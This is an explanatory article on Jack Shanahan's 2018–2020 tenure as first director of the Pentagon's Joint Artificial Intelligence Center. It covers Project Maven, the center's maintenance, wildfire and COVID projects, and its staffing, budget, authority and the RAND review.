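# Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan as director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2018–2020

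## How did Shanahan come to lead the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center?

Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan, a now-retired Air Force officer, came to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project that used computer vision (software that recognizes objects in images) to help intelligence analysts search drone video. The department created the JAIC in June 2018 to speed up the use of artificial intelligence across the armed forces, and merged it into a larger office in 2022. Shanahan was its first director, from around the end of 2018 until he stepped down to retire at the start of June 2020.

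The appointment mattered because Maven was nearly the Pentagon's only precedent. Paul Scharre, an autonomous weapons expert at the Center for a New American Security, called it the department's first serious attempt to cut through red tape and deliver AI tools quickly. In Defense One's *Project Maven Overseer Will Lead Pentagon's New AI Center* (2018), he said the new center was "in many ways, an expansion of what Maven started". By picking Maven's director, the Pentagon also adopted Maven's approach, which was to buy from commercial companies, field an imperfect tool early, and improve it with the people who use it. Nobody yet knew whether a method that had worked on drone video would work in the rest of the military.

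Shanahan was an intelligence and operations officer rather than a technologist. His official U.S. Air Force biography, *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*, lists a chemistry degree from the University of Michigan and early years as a weapons system officer in F-4 and F-15E fighters. From 2003 he commanded an intelligence group, a command-and-control wing and the 55th Wing in Nebraska. He also worked in global operations on the Joint Staff before taking over the Air Force's intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance agency. His last command before the Pentagon was the 25th Air Force, where he led 30,000 people in intelligence work around the world. He described the mixture to Atkinson and Whisman as "a dog's breakfast" in *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan*, a 2021 podcast from a Washington technology think tank. In August 2015 he became Director for Defense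 Intelligence (Warfighter Support), a post under the Pentagon's intelligence chief, where he encountered the video problem.

### Project Maven

Analysts faced a backlog of drone footage. A single drone of the kinds then flying against the Islamic State (ISIS) produced many terabytes of data a day, Gregory Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and a team of analysts working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of it. They spent much of their time counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide, and nobody looked at most of the footage. Steve Blank, in *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*, paraphrased a 2020 talk in which Shanahan described analysts staring at video for 12 hours a shift. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), a report on one of his speeches, said that adding 1,000 analysts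 was neither realistic nor feasible.

Shanahan gave the problem to Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps colonel on his staff, and they looked first inside the Pentagon. According to Shanahan, its research laboratories were doing some of the best AI work in the world but had nothing analysts could use within six months to a year. Advisers at the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office that scouts commercial technology, and at In-Q-Tel, an independent nonprofit that invests in technology for the CIA and other agencies, told him to consider how much video YouTube handled every day. They said industry already had solutions, and the companies he then approached pointed him to computer vision.

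After a demonstration, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, founded the project on April 26, 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work assigned the role of director to whoever held Shanahan's intelligence post and had the team report directly to him each month. The team's first task was to provide software to detect and classify objects in video from small and mid-altitude drones and alert analysts to them. Work wanted the team to organize data labeling, find computing power, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

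Cukor led the work with a founding team of six, none of them an expert in AI or even computer science. By Shanahan's account, they had four Silicon Valley startups on contract within four months and Google two months later. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. In October 2017, Shanahan pitched the project to more than 300 people from industry and academia, according to Air University's *Project Maven industry day pursues artificial intelligence for DoD challenges*.

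The companies brought algorithms but lacked the right data. Shanahan told Adam Stone of C4ISRNET, a defense trade publication, in 2019 that he had yet to see a commercial product that worked on a military problem without changes. To train a computer-vision model, people label the objects in a set of images, and the training process adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. A model trained on other kinds of pictures may do badly on drone video, so Maven needed real footage from the Middle East and people to label it. Staff drove pickup trucks from site to site to collect tapes, and perhaps ten hours of a 12-hour flight might show clouds, or nothing happening on the ground.

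The team started with 38 classes of objects, Cukor explained in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* (2017). By that December, Allen reported, people had labeled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. Traditional government computers were practically useless for training the algorithms, so the team built its own clusters of graphics processors. Before either job was finished, analysts who knew the fight against ISIS tried early versions of the algorithms and told the developers when they were on the wrong track.

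In early December 2017, analysts supporting real drone missions received the first algorithms. Shanahan has since said this was within six months of the project's founding. Work's memo was more than seven months old by then, so Allen's count of six months from the start of the project's funding fits the memo's date better. Either way, this was very quick for an institution whose purchases usually take years.

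Shanahan conceded that the first version was "relatively crude and brittle". In Afghanistan, it could not identify women in full-length black burqas, who had not appeared in its training footage. The fix was to collect the new footage, retrain on it and send out an improved version. The first updates took four or five months, but some later ones came about every two weeks. Shanahan concluded that an AI tool left alone for six months becomes useless, so the Pentagon has to pay for constant revision rather than a finished product. He took this rule with him to the JAIC.

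It is unclear how much Maven helped. Allen called its success "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from users, but gave no error rates and no count of hours saved. Cukor hoped in 2017 that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, while Shanahan recalled in 2020 that the team had wanted a hundredfold improvement. Maven did show that a small team could get commercial AI into a combat theater within a year and keep improving it there, which was enough for the Pentagon's next step.

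### Why the Pentagon wanted a center

Maven's charter covered only intelligence. Work's memo directed the team to take on other intelligence missions once the drone project succeeded, but gave it no mandate for maintenance, medicine or logistics.

The idea of a broader body was older than Maven. In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon's leaders, recommended "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied research in AI and machine learning, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Defense One, though, named Work as the center's real originator. Shanahan similarly recalls, in Blank's paraphrase, that after a couple of years of Maven, Work was eager as deputy secretary to move beyond intelligence. That timing cannot be quite right, because Work left office in 2017, only months after Maven began. He may well have pressed the case before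 he left, and he certainly welcomed the center from outside, but someone else ordered its creation.

Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan, a different man from Jack Shanahan, signed the memo establishing the JAIC on June 27, 2018. He placed the center under the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer (CIO), Dana Deasy. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that Deasy had 30 days to propose a first list of projects, and that the center was to start work on them within 90 days. Patrick Shanahan had already chosen Project Maven as the first project on the list.

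A few weeks later, on August 13, President Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. Section 238 required the secretary of defense to produce a strategic plan for AI and, within a year, to name a senior official to coordinate its development and demonstration, as CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018) and Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018) describe. The JAIC was already almost seven weeks old, so the law did not create it. Deasy (2018), in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, told Congress only that the law and the center had "dovetailed". Shanahan (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, testified that the Pentagon had borrowed elements of the section's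 language to frame the center's roles. He also remembered Congress pushing the department hard in this direction, which it could have done well before passing the law.

The third document was the Pentagon's first AI strategy. Patrick Shanahan approved the classified version in June 2018, and the Department of Defense released a public summary on February 12, 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In the summary, the department argued that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages, and that without its own AI the United States would be left with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". The department made the JAIC the focal point for carrying out the strategy.

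### What the center had to do

The founding memo, quoted in National Law Review's *Department of Defense Establishes Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2018), directed the center to accelerate the delivery of AI-enabled capabilities, scale their impact across the department, and synchronize the department's AI activities.

Accelerating delivery meant taking AI that already worked somewhere, usually in industry, and getting it to military users quickly. The center would run its own projects, called national mission initiatives. Each would address a problem that several services shared and have a team of JAIC staff and specialists on loan. The center would also help individual services, commands or agencies with their own projects, called component mission initiatives.

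Maven had to build its own data pipeline and computing clusters from scratch, and few later projects would finish if each had to do the same. To make scaling possible, the JAIC was to turn what it made for its early projects into shared data, tools, standards and cloud services that other developers could use.

The center was meant to synchronize the Pentagon's AI projects. Futurism reported in 2018 that there were already around 600, and several could easily have been solving the same problem. Services and agencies had to coordinate any AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year with the center. Shanahan told the Senate that this did not give the center control over how they ran those projects or spent the money. The center would instead get them to use common tools, test rigorously and share what they learned.

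The Pentagon's research and engineering branch kept its job of developing new AI when the JAIC opened, so the JAIC was not a research laboratory. That branch includes the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which works on the next wave of AI and on technology that may take many years to mature. Shanahan called Maven and the JAIC "AI Now" and called DARPA and the laboratories "AI Next." He and Deasy both said that the researchers would pass on techniques that were ready for use, and that the JAIC would send back data, user feedback and lessons from the field.

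The organization chart did not divide the work this cleanly. Michael Griffin, the head of research and engineering, was a far more prominent advocate of AI than Deasy but had no clearly specified role in the new center. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon would have to work that out over time. The Defense Innovation Board had also asked for a body to propel applied research. The Pentagon built a center that put fielding first, which was the part of the work Shanahan had done.

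### The appointment

Shanahan gave his fullest account of how he got the job to Atkinson and Whisman. The Pentagon had no senior official for AI, he said, and it wanted a military officer because the director would work closely with generals and admirals in the other services. He had the rank and "a little bit of experience" from nearly two years with Maven. He agreed after what he called a "long, hard reflective process". He also credited luck, saying the outcome would come up once in a hundred rolls of the dice. That is modest, given how few senior officers had fielded any machine learning, but he is right that he reached the job through one intelligence post, which he held when the work required computer vision.

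The sources disagree about when Shanahan came to lead the center. Stone writes in the introduction to the 2019 interview that Pentagon leaders chose him in mid-2018. Shanahan's own stories can also suggest that date, since he describes having to set up the center with no people, no money and nowhere to live, which fits the summer of 2018 better than the following winter.

Records from the time suggest that Shanahan became director in December 2018. On December 11, Deasy testified to the House about the center and described it as "up and running". Defense One first reported Shanahan's selection on December 14, citing Pentagon officials who spoke on background, and added that Brendan McCord, who had joined Maven that June, would stay on as the JAIC's chief architect. Five days later, C4ISRNET's *How DoD is getting serious about artificial intelligence* (2018) still described Deasy as leading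 the center and Shanahan as expected to take over. Shanahan's Air Force biography dates both the end of his time at Maven and the start of his directorship to December 2018. On March 12, 2019, however, he told the Senate that he had been in the position "a little over two months", which implies a start in early January.

The Pentagon had probably chosen Shanahan by mid-December and formally appointed him that month, and he probably took over the daily work around the New Year. Someone may have asked him about the job in the summer, which would be consistent with his long reflection, but Deasy ran the JAIC for its first six months.

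## Which projects did he choose, and what did they deliver?

Shanahan began with helicopter maintenance and disaster relief, then added cyber defense, health and office automation over the following year. None of these projects involved weapons. The JAIC began work on combat projects in his last months, and they were still at an early stage when he left. The center's clearest result was a model that warns of engine trouble in one regiment's helicopters.

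### Who led each kind of project

The JAIC led the national mission initiatives. The services, commands and agencies, which the Pentagon calls components, led the component mission initiatives and had to organize their own teams. In his written statement to the Senate, Shanahan said the JAIC would usually take national initiatives from the National Defense Strategy, though a commander with a problem could also nominate one.

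Components could also go ahead without the JAIC, so Shanahan had to give them a reason to work with it. At the March 2019 hearing, he said he would offer funding and ready-made data and tools (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense*, 2021). He planned to spend about $30 million on six to ten component initiatives in fiscal year 2020, roughly $3 million to $5 million each. The candidates ranged from war planning to identifying people at risk of harming themselves.

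The two kinds of project overlapped in practice. The first national initiative grew out of work that a single Army regiment had started years earlier. By the summer of 2020 the JAIC simply called its own six projects "mission initiatives."

### Why helicopters and wildfires came first

Shanahan said at an August 2019 briefing, covered by Breaking Defense, that everyone who advised the Pentagon on AI had told it to start small, prove the idea and then scale up. He told the Senate that the center needed "early, demonstrable wins." Most people in the department had never used an AI tool, and he thought they would keep treating AI as science fiction until they had. He expected that once a few of them had seen a tool work, others would ask for their own.

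He chose the H-60 helicopter family, which includes the Black Hawk, partly because he believed there was enough data to train a model. The return on investment would be fairly easy to define, and the secretary of defense was already pressing the services to keep more aircraft ready to fly. Several services fly the H-60, so a tool that worked for one might help the others. Disaster relief let the JAIC reuse lessons from Maven about analyzing aerial video, on a mission that few people would object to.

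Mistakes would also do less harm than in combat. Shanahan told West Point's Combating Terrorism Center that the early projects had taught the department how to manage AI programs "without disrupting existing operations or risking lives." His claim about not risking lives is more convincing for maintenance, where a mechanic can inspect the engine before acting on a prediction, than for wildfires, where an inaccurate map could send a crew the wrong way.

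Shanahan wanted every project to start as Maven had, with a minimum viable product, a first version just good enough to try. He said Maven's first release was 50 to 60 percent of the way to its eventual goal. According to Blank's paraphrase of Shanahan's 2020 talk, developers would tell users how a tool had done in testing, and users would decide whether that was good enough. The method depends on users who will accept a weak first version. Shanahan said in August 2019 that special operations troops were demanding unfinished tools, but the head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command had just compared Maven's AI to a three-year-old and was not ready to rely on it.

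### Predictive maintenance

The Pentagon spends $78 billion a year on maintenance, according to the JAIC's *Mission Ready*, a July 2020 post about the project. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and repair records to estimate which parts are likely to fail soon, so mechanics can choose when to deal with them.

The JAIC's partner was the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, which flies special operations forces, often in harsh conditions. The regiment was an early adopter, willing to try a tool before others and report what worked. Jason Slusser, who was a maintenance technology officer in Army special operations aviation, writes in *The Power of Data Analytics in Aviation Sustainment* that the regiment had set up its own maintenance data system in 2011 because nobody could agree on what it cost to fly a helicopter. One early finding, which required no AI, was that most flights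 in the United States took place during the mechanics' working hours, when the aircraft were not there to repair, so the regiment changed the hours.

In 2018, at the JAIC's first meeting on predictive maintenance, the regiment raised a problem with the YT-706 engine in its MH-60M helicopters. Its live data showed that the engine was the leading cause of cost, mission problems and maintenance work in those aircraft. The JAIC decided to start with hot starts, in which an engine overheats as it starts up and the crew has to shut it down. Shanahan told Stone that in the deserts of the Middle East sand "basically melts into the engine," with possibly catastrophic results. In GovCIO's *DOD CIO Discusses JAIC Progress and Cloud Technology*, Deasy also described the sand turning to glass.

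Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the Engine Health Model from the regiment's flight recorder data. The university's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021) describes how they looked for combinations of temperature, pressure, engine speed and other variables that tended to come before trouble. Because the regiment maintains its helicopters very well, nearly all the data came from healthy engines, which left few examples of failure for a model to learn from. The researchers partly made up for this by building the physics of the engine into their models, so that the software had less to learn from the data.

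The finished model estimates the probability of a hot start. Carnegie Mellon supplied it as a script, and the regiment's own programmers packaged it and put it on their network. They also built a laptop kit for places with poor connections, so that a user can download data from the helicopter, run the model and see the predictions on the spot.

Shanahan told Stone that the JAIC delivered its first model in March 2019 and that the original sand problem led to 12 lines of effort. Routine use took longer. In July 2020, about 16 months after that first delivery, the JAIC listed the transfer of the Engine Health Model from Carnegie Mellon to the regiment among its "most recent milestones." By then the regiment was using the model's predictions to plan maintenance and to keep doubtful engines off critical or remote missions.

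Poor data caused much of the trouble. In his opening statement at a March 2019 hearing, Shanahan said there was enough data to train algorithms for the H-60. But in written answers for the same hearing, he said existing maintenance data was often not good enough for AI because important elements were missing, wrong or recorded too coarsely. The services also kept inconsistent records for related aircraft. The Navy blamed some of its gaps on limited bandwidth at sea.

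These problems persisted in May 2020, when the JAIC asked companies, universities and other agencies for help. Nextgov's *Pentagon Wants Better Data For Its Predictive Aircraft Maintenance AI* (2020) reported that the center was struggling with inaccurate and incomplete histories, applying models trained on old data to live data, and giving mechanics predictions they could trust. The request concerned the T700 engine rather than the regiment's YT-706, so success with one would not necessarily carry over to the other.

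A second tool, the Work Unit Code Corrector, corrected codes in the repair records. Mechanics give each repair a code for the part involved, and many of the codes were too general or wrong. The tool reads the mechanic's written description and predicts first the two digits for the part's general group, then the full code of up to eight digits. By December 2020, six months after Shanahan left, it had corrected more than 400,000 old entries, according to the JAIC (2020). The regiment then paid out of its own budget to adapt the tool for its two other helicopter types, which suggests it found the tool useful.

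Nobody has published a measured effect on the helicopters, such as fewer engine failures, fewer aborted missions or more aircraft ready to fly. The closest evidence is a statement in a JAIC press release from Steven Blasey, a maintenance technology director in the regiment's parent command. Blasey said the JAIC had helped it put predictive tools into use three to five years sooner than it could have alone, and that the tools had already had "a significant impact on our mission." His command was a JAIC partner, and the release includes no figures to check his estimate against.

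Early results from the Defense Innovation Unit's prototypes pointed to potential cuts in unscheduled maintenance of 28 percent across six subsystems of the E-3 radar plane and more than 32 percent across ten subsystems of the C-5 cargo plane. The E-3 prototype began by testing predictions against historical records. The JAIC planned to extend this work to other aircraft and vehicles, but the percentages are projections from the unit's prototypes, not JAIC results.

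The JAIC later expanded the initiative to include supply and renamed it Joint Logistics. Carnegie Mellon's project for the center ended in September 2020, but its researchers kept working on the problem for the Army. In another JAIC collaboration, Georgia Tech engineers and the Air Force built a tool that reconstructed corrupted sensor data from 6,500 hours of flight.

### Disaster relief

The California wildfires and East Coast hurricanes of 2018 prompted the disaster project. Firefighters often received a new map only once or twice a day, and it could be eight or more hours old when it arrived, according to the JAIC (2019). The center wanted to fly drones over a fire, have software find the burning areas in the video, and send the fire line to a map on responders' mobile devices in near real time.

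The JAIC hired CrowdAI, a startup that later described itself in a presentation as the center's first AI vendor (CrowdAI, 2020). The company trained a model called FireNet on labeled video of past fires, much as Maven had used labeled drone footage.

In mid-2019 Shanahan told Stone that the first prototype would arrive that August, and that tools for fire lines, floods, damage assessment and blocked roads would follow over the next six months.

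The fire tool came closest to meeting that schedule. In September 2019 the JAIC announced field tests with the California National Guard for that fall. Geoawesome reports that the system mapped a fire near Santa Clarita from drone video shot that year, but the Guard's 163rd Attack Wing was still testing it in 2020. According to Freethink's *Predator drones are using AI to create faster fire maps*, which retells a WIRED report, the wing's usual mapping process took three to six hours, and the software took 30 minutes or less. No one has published figures on how accurate the maps were, or shown that crews fought a fire differently because of them.

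It is also unclear how long the Guard used FireNet. CrowdAI described it as "in use today" in 2020 and again in CrowdAI (2023), but this is weak evidence because the company was promoting its product. The Pentagon considered a nationwide rollout. The same California wing later worked with Project Theia, another AI tool for aerial video (U.S. Army, *National Guard employs AI to battle wildfires, improve disaster response*), so FireNet may have left part of the problem unsolved.

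The flood and damage assessment tools were still in development around the time Shanahan had expected to deliver them. In July 2019 the JAIC was still looking for software to find people and infrastructure affected by floods, Defense One's *How DOD is using AI to speed disaster relief* (2019) reported. That November the mapping company Esri and its partner Figure Eight won a contract to develop prototypes for assessing disaster damage, according to Martin (2019). At the start of 2020 the center did another round of market research, FedScoop (2020) reported. There is no public sign that responders received a tool for blocked roads.

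### Cyber defense, health, office work and COVID-19

Most of the smaller projects did not get past planning or early development under Shanahan. The cyber project, with US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, aimed to help defenders notice suspicious events, map military networks and identify compromised accounts. The health project covered medical records, medical images and suicide prevention. Shanahan expected it to produce results fairly soon because commercial companies had already done so much of the work, but after the center's first year he still described it as something the center was "embarking" on.

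He had similar hopes for office automation, software that takes over repetitive clerical work. He told senators that it might be where the Pentagon could save the most effort, though it was not "headline-grabbing." The JAIC had not been working on it when he arrived. He wanted a small office to help other parts of the department adopt it, starting with finance, and agreed that automation could help the Pentagon pass an audit. There are no published savings from this work.

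The JAIC moved much faster during the pandemic. In late March 2020 it began Project Salus with the National Guard and US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America. The team combined data from many sources to predict where supplies would run short, according to a JAIC (2020) post. The first uses included tracking masks and ventilators. The JAIC called the result a prototype dashboard, while ExecutiveGov, summarizing a Defense One report, wrote that the center had deployed it to the Guard's and Northern Command's systems. Both descriptions may be right, since Shanahan's approach was to put prototypes into use. Neither account includes a comparison of the predictions with actual shortages.

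### The Joint Common Foundation

The JAIC planned to share the data and tools from its early projects through the Joint Common Foundation, a platform on the Pentagon's cloud. A programmer in any service would be able to find data and AI tools there, build and test a model, and send it to users without first spending months setting up computers and getting security approvals.

Shanahan later said that the JAIC's roughly 200 people, including contractors, would probably not change how the whole Pentagon did AI. He expected the center to last a few years and "go away" without products that everyone could take off the shelf.

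On August 30, 2019, Shanahan was promising the JAIC's common platform soon. The Defense Daily headline was *DoD's Joint AI Center to Deliver New Common Platform Within Six Months*, which would have meant by the end of February 2020. Around the end of 2019, he told the Combating Terrorism Center that the platform was still "being designed." In October 2020, four months after he left, he said the JAIC was still building it. He also said that, with some very limited exceptions, the department was not close to letting troops design an app on the spot, wherever they were, with this kind of support.

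Part of the delay was outside his control. The foundation was supposed to run on JEDI, a department-wide cloud program that was badly behind schedule. Shanahan told the Senate that a team could still build a single tool without a common cloud, but he thought such tools would be less effective and much harder to spread.

### The turn to warfighting

Shanahan had always meant for the JAIC to move on to combat projects. In March 2019 he told senators that it was planning a large project for fiscal year 2020 on operations against "peer competitors," meaning militaries about as capable as America's. By August he was calling it "AI for maneuver and fires" and said it would be the center's biggest project for the coming year. "Fires" means artillery, air strikes and other attacks on targets.

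The plan was mostly about information. Commanders receive data from many systems that may contradict one another, and their staffs often reconcile it with spreadsheets and sticky notes. Shanahan wanted AI to combine intelligence, sensor data and the positions of friendly units into one picture. Another part of the project would get artillery or air support to troops faster when they asked for it. The team had just obtained tens of thousands of real requests from Iraq and Afghanistan for this work. He also listed target development and swarms of autonomous machines, so the project was much more closely tied to killing than the wildfire mapping was.

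He had no money for the project in fiscal year 2019, but was optimistic about seeing progress in a couple of areas by about April 2020. The first versions would again be minimum viable products.

The JAIC soon renamed the initiative Joint Warfighting, and its contents kept changing. Around the end of 2019, Shanahan's list included ground reconnaissance by autonomous vehicles, the work of operations centers, and targeting. He said every part was "very much in the early stages." On his last day in the job, according to FedScoop's *Military's AI hub is ready to think about war*, he gave a different list that included electronic warfare, military transport and logistics, and "Overmatch," which meant using AI to bring more firepower than the enemy. Both lists included help with directing fire and linking sensors and commanders across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Some change is normal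 while a team works out which problems AI can help with, but after more than a year of planning, the JAIC had not announced that troops were using any Joint Warfighting tool.

In May 2020 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchases for many federal agencies, announced a five-year, $800 million order to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for work for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The work included labeling and managing data, developing AI products, and moving them into existing military systems (GSA, 2020). Booz Allen would bring in smaller companies as subcontractors.

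The $800 million was a ceiling. The order committed the government to a first year, with options to continue until May 2025. Shortly before the order was due to end, the government had obligated $443.2 million, about 55 percent of the ceiling, according to contract data compiled by HigherGov. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, so the amount paid by then may have been lower. Work began on May 8, 2020, about three weeks before Shanahan left, so nearly all of it took place under his successors. The contract data now lists the order under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the larger organization that absorbed the JAIC.

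## Did the center have the staff, money and authority for its task?

By early 2020 Shanahan had a budget of almost $250 million a year. Permanent staff arrived slowly, and he never had the power to direct or stop AI projects run by other parts of the Pentagon. The lack of authority hurt the center most, because its task was to spread AI across the department and the military services owned most of the projects, data and people.

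### Staff

The center started with two people. In March 2019 Shanahan told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had 30 and expected more than 50 within five months. The military services and other offices had lent him these first staff. The center was to get its permanent posts only in fiscal year 2020, which began in October 2019. It was to have 75, 59 civilian and 16 military, according to *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a study by the nonprofit RAND Corporation. In October 2020 Shanahan said the center had roughly 200 people.

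These figures count different things, so they are a poor measure of how fast the center grew. The 30 were people working there, the 75 were unfilled posts, and the 200 included contractors.

Most of the early staff were military officers on six-month assignments. When Tarraf and colleagues did their interviews in the spring and summer of 2019, the center expected to lose 70 percent of its personnel. It planned to keep the next group for 12 months, but even that was short for the work. The helicopter engine model took more than a year to get from first delivery to the regiment's own network.

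Many people applied for the center's policy jobs, but few applied for technical ones. In written answers to the Senate, Shanahan blamed pay and asked Congress for relief from a federal pay cap, then $166,500. He also wanted to offer bonuses to employees who moved to the center from other defense offices, because the rules allowed retention bonuses only for people about to leave government. A special personnel system for cyber jobs let him pay closer to market rates, but he said it did not solve everything. He told senators that he could ask the military services to lend him their best AI talent, but that "there's just not enough to go around."

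People elsewhere in the department told the RAND team much the same about salaries, and added that hiring took too long. Most still thought the Pentagon could compete by offering important and interesting problems. The center's senior hires give that view some support. In 2019 it hired a chief science officer, a chief of acquisitions and a chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, who came from the Silicon Valley software industry.

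### Money

The center had received less than $90 million by February 2019. The next month the White House asked Congress for $208.8 million for fiscal year 2020, which FedScoop's *White House looks to fund DOD's Joint AI Center* described as the first big investment in the center. That sum covered only research and development, and Shanahan told the Senate that the center's total was $268 million, compared with $250 million for Project Maven and $409 million for DARPA. Maven was to get nearly as much as the center, although it was a single project and the center was supposed to serve the whole department.

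Congress cut $25 million from the center's research and development request and enacted $183.8 million, according to the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2021 Budget Estimates* (2020). The center's research money was part of the budget of that agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's information technology. The Pentagon requested less research money for fiscal year 2021, $132.1 million.

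The center's total budget was nevertheless going up. Inside Defense reported Shanahan's figures for research plus operations and maintenance as $242 million for 2020 and a requested $290 million for 2021. Subtracting the research money leaves about $58 million for operations and maintenance in 2020 and $158 million in 2021, which accounts for all of the proposed growth.

The money also came late. Congress did not finish the 2020 spending bills until December 2019, more than two months into the fiscal year, and the center's budget plan scheduled the main contract award for March 2020. Shanahan had told reporters in August 2019 that 2020 would be a "breakout year," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon AI Leader Optimistic About More Money, New Projects in 2020*, but he left at the start of June, so he had only a few months to use the center's first large budget.

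Oddly, under the March 2019 plan, the center's research money would fall after the first year to about 16 percent of the 2020 request and stay there, according to the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The February 2020 plan was very different.

| Fiscal year | March 2019 plan ($ million) | February 2020 plan ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 208.8 (requested) | 183.8 (enacted) |
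| 2021 | 34.1 | 132.1 (requested) |
| 2022 | 34.1 | 128.0 |
| 2023 | 34.1 | 136.0 |
| 2024 | 34.1 | 145.0 |
| 2025 | not included | 154.8 |

The $34.1 million was probably a placeholder. It is the same to the nearest thousand dollars in all four years, which would be odd for a real program, and the document doesn't explain the drop. Project Maven's page in the same budget, *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team*, shows a similar fall, from $221.2 million in 2020 to about $45 million a year. A year later the Pentagon raised Maven's 2021 figure as well, to $250.1 million, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Teams*. It is very unlikely that the Pentagon planned to cut both of its best-known AI efforts by about four-fifths, then reversed both decisions within a year.

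The placeholder could still have done harm, because for most of Shanahan's first year, anyone thinking of joining the center or building on its platform could look up its future funding and find almost none. The revised plan gave the center about four times as much for 2021 through 2024, but kept research money below the 2020 level in every year to 2025.

### Authority

The founding memo's coordination rule applied to AI initiatives above $15 million a year. For smaller ones, the memo only "highly encouraged" the services to collaborate with the center. The director was also to keep an account of AI projects across the department.

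Nine months later, Shanahan told senators that the $15 million rule was "not fully in place yet." He had a count of 511 projects from fiscal year 2018 that focused mainly on AI, but he could not yet say whether they served a common purpose. He wanted to start by learning the purpose and cost of the 2020 projects, and he assured the services that he was not trying to take their budgets.

The center had difficulty identifying the services' AI projects and spending because the department had no agreed way of deciding what counted as an AI initiative, or who should decide. Breaking Defense reported that the department's budgets also did not list AI separately when it was a small part of something larger, such as a weapons system. A service could therefore run a substantial AI project that was not recorded as one. For 2020, the center relied on other Pentagon offices to ask the services for figures,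 and the CIO planned to start recording AI spending in the department's technology budget the following year.

If the center found two services paying for the same thing, or a project that made no sense, it could only advise the services involved. Shanahan did not complain about this in public at first. At the March 2019 hearing, senators asked him twice whether he had the authority he needed, and he said yes both times. But he added, "I reserve the right, 1 year into this, to come back."

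In October 2019 Deputy Secretary David Norquist named the center's director the senior official for coordinating AI, a post Congress had required in Section 238. The title made Shanahan more prominent, but Breaking Defense reported that he could still only give the services guidance. The center and the research and engineering branch had until April 2020 to plan what the role would involve.

### The RAND study

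Section 238 also required a study of AI in the department. In December 2018 Shanahan asked RAND to do it, and RAND published the result a year later. The researchers interviewed 59 people in the Pentagon and nine elsewhere in the federal government. They also interviewed 25 people from industry and nine academics to learn how other organizations had adopted AI. They wrote six historical case studies and reviewed the department's AI spending in an annex that is not public.

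Tarraf and colleagues wrote that the Pentagon had failed to give the center the visibility, authority and resource commitments it needed, "making it exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed."

The researchers also used "visibility" to mean how well people understood the center's role. People across the department, and those in industry who had heard of the center, could not say what it was for or how it fitted with the services. Some wanted a powerful agency, while others wanted a small center of expertise that would set testing standards. People within the same organization sometimes disagreed about this. The researchers suspected that the Pentagon itself had not decided what it wanted.

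They concluded that the center could catalogue the department's AI projects but had no clear means of enforcing coordination. They said they had no basis for judging whether the amount of money was right, but they objected to the lack of a long-term commitment, because the companies they interviewed had needed large and growing budgets over several years to change how they worked. The interviews ended in August 2019, when the published plan still showed funding dropping to $34.1 million, so the February 2020 budget addressed at least part of this complaint.

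The researchers also faulted the center itself, which had no five-year road map. They summarized its mission as scaling AI and its impact across the department, and found this too vague to produce one. Without a more precise goal, they warned, its initiatives could become a collection of separate projects. Pentagon interviewees preferred the Joint Common Foundation to the projects Shanahan had chosen. Some hoped the platform would help them with security approvals or get other offices to share data.

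Tarraf and colleagues recommended that the first road map concentrate on enterprise AI, their term for tools used in office work, records and other settings where the Pentagon controls the conditions and mistakes do little harm. In a later summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues gave the timeline behind this recommendation. Counting from 2019, they expected large-scale use of enterprise AI within five years, of most mission-support tools in five to ten years, and of most AI in weapons and combat after more than ten years.

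Shanahan was instead moving toward combat projects. He had reason to, since the Pentagon had justified the center by pointing to China and Russia, and better office software would do little to counter either. But the researchers had a good argument for leaving combat projects until later. The center had few technical people and little control over the data, and it would need both most for combat projects.

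Breaking Defense questioned how far to trust a study that the center's own director ordered and that recommends giving the center more power. It added that RAND is not known for challenging the premises of the Pentagon's questions. The study's criticism of the center's planning suggests that Shanahan did not simply commission a favorable report. The finding on authority also rests on facts that he had told the Senate himself. The case for centralizing is weaker because it relies on interviews with companies, whose chief executives can give orders in a way that nobody below the Pentagon's top leaders can.

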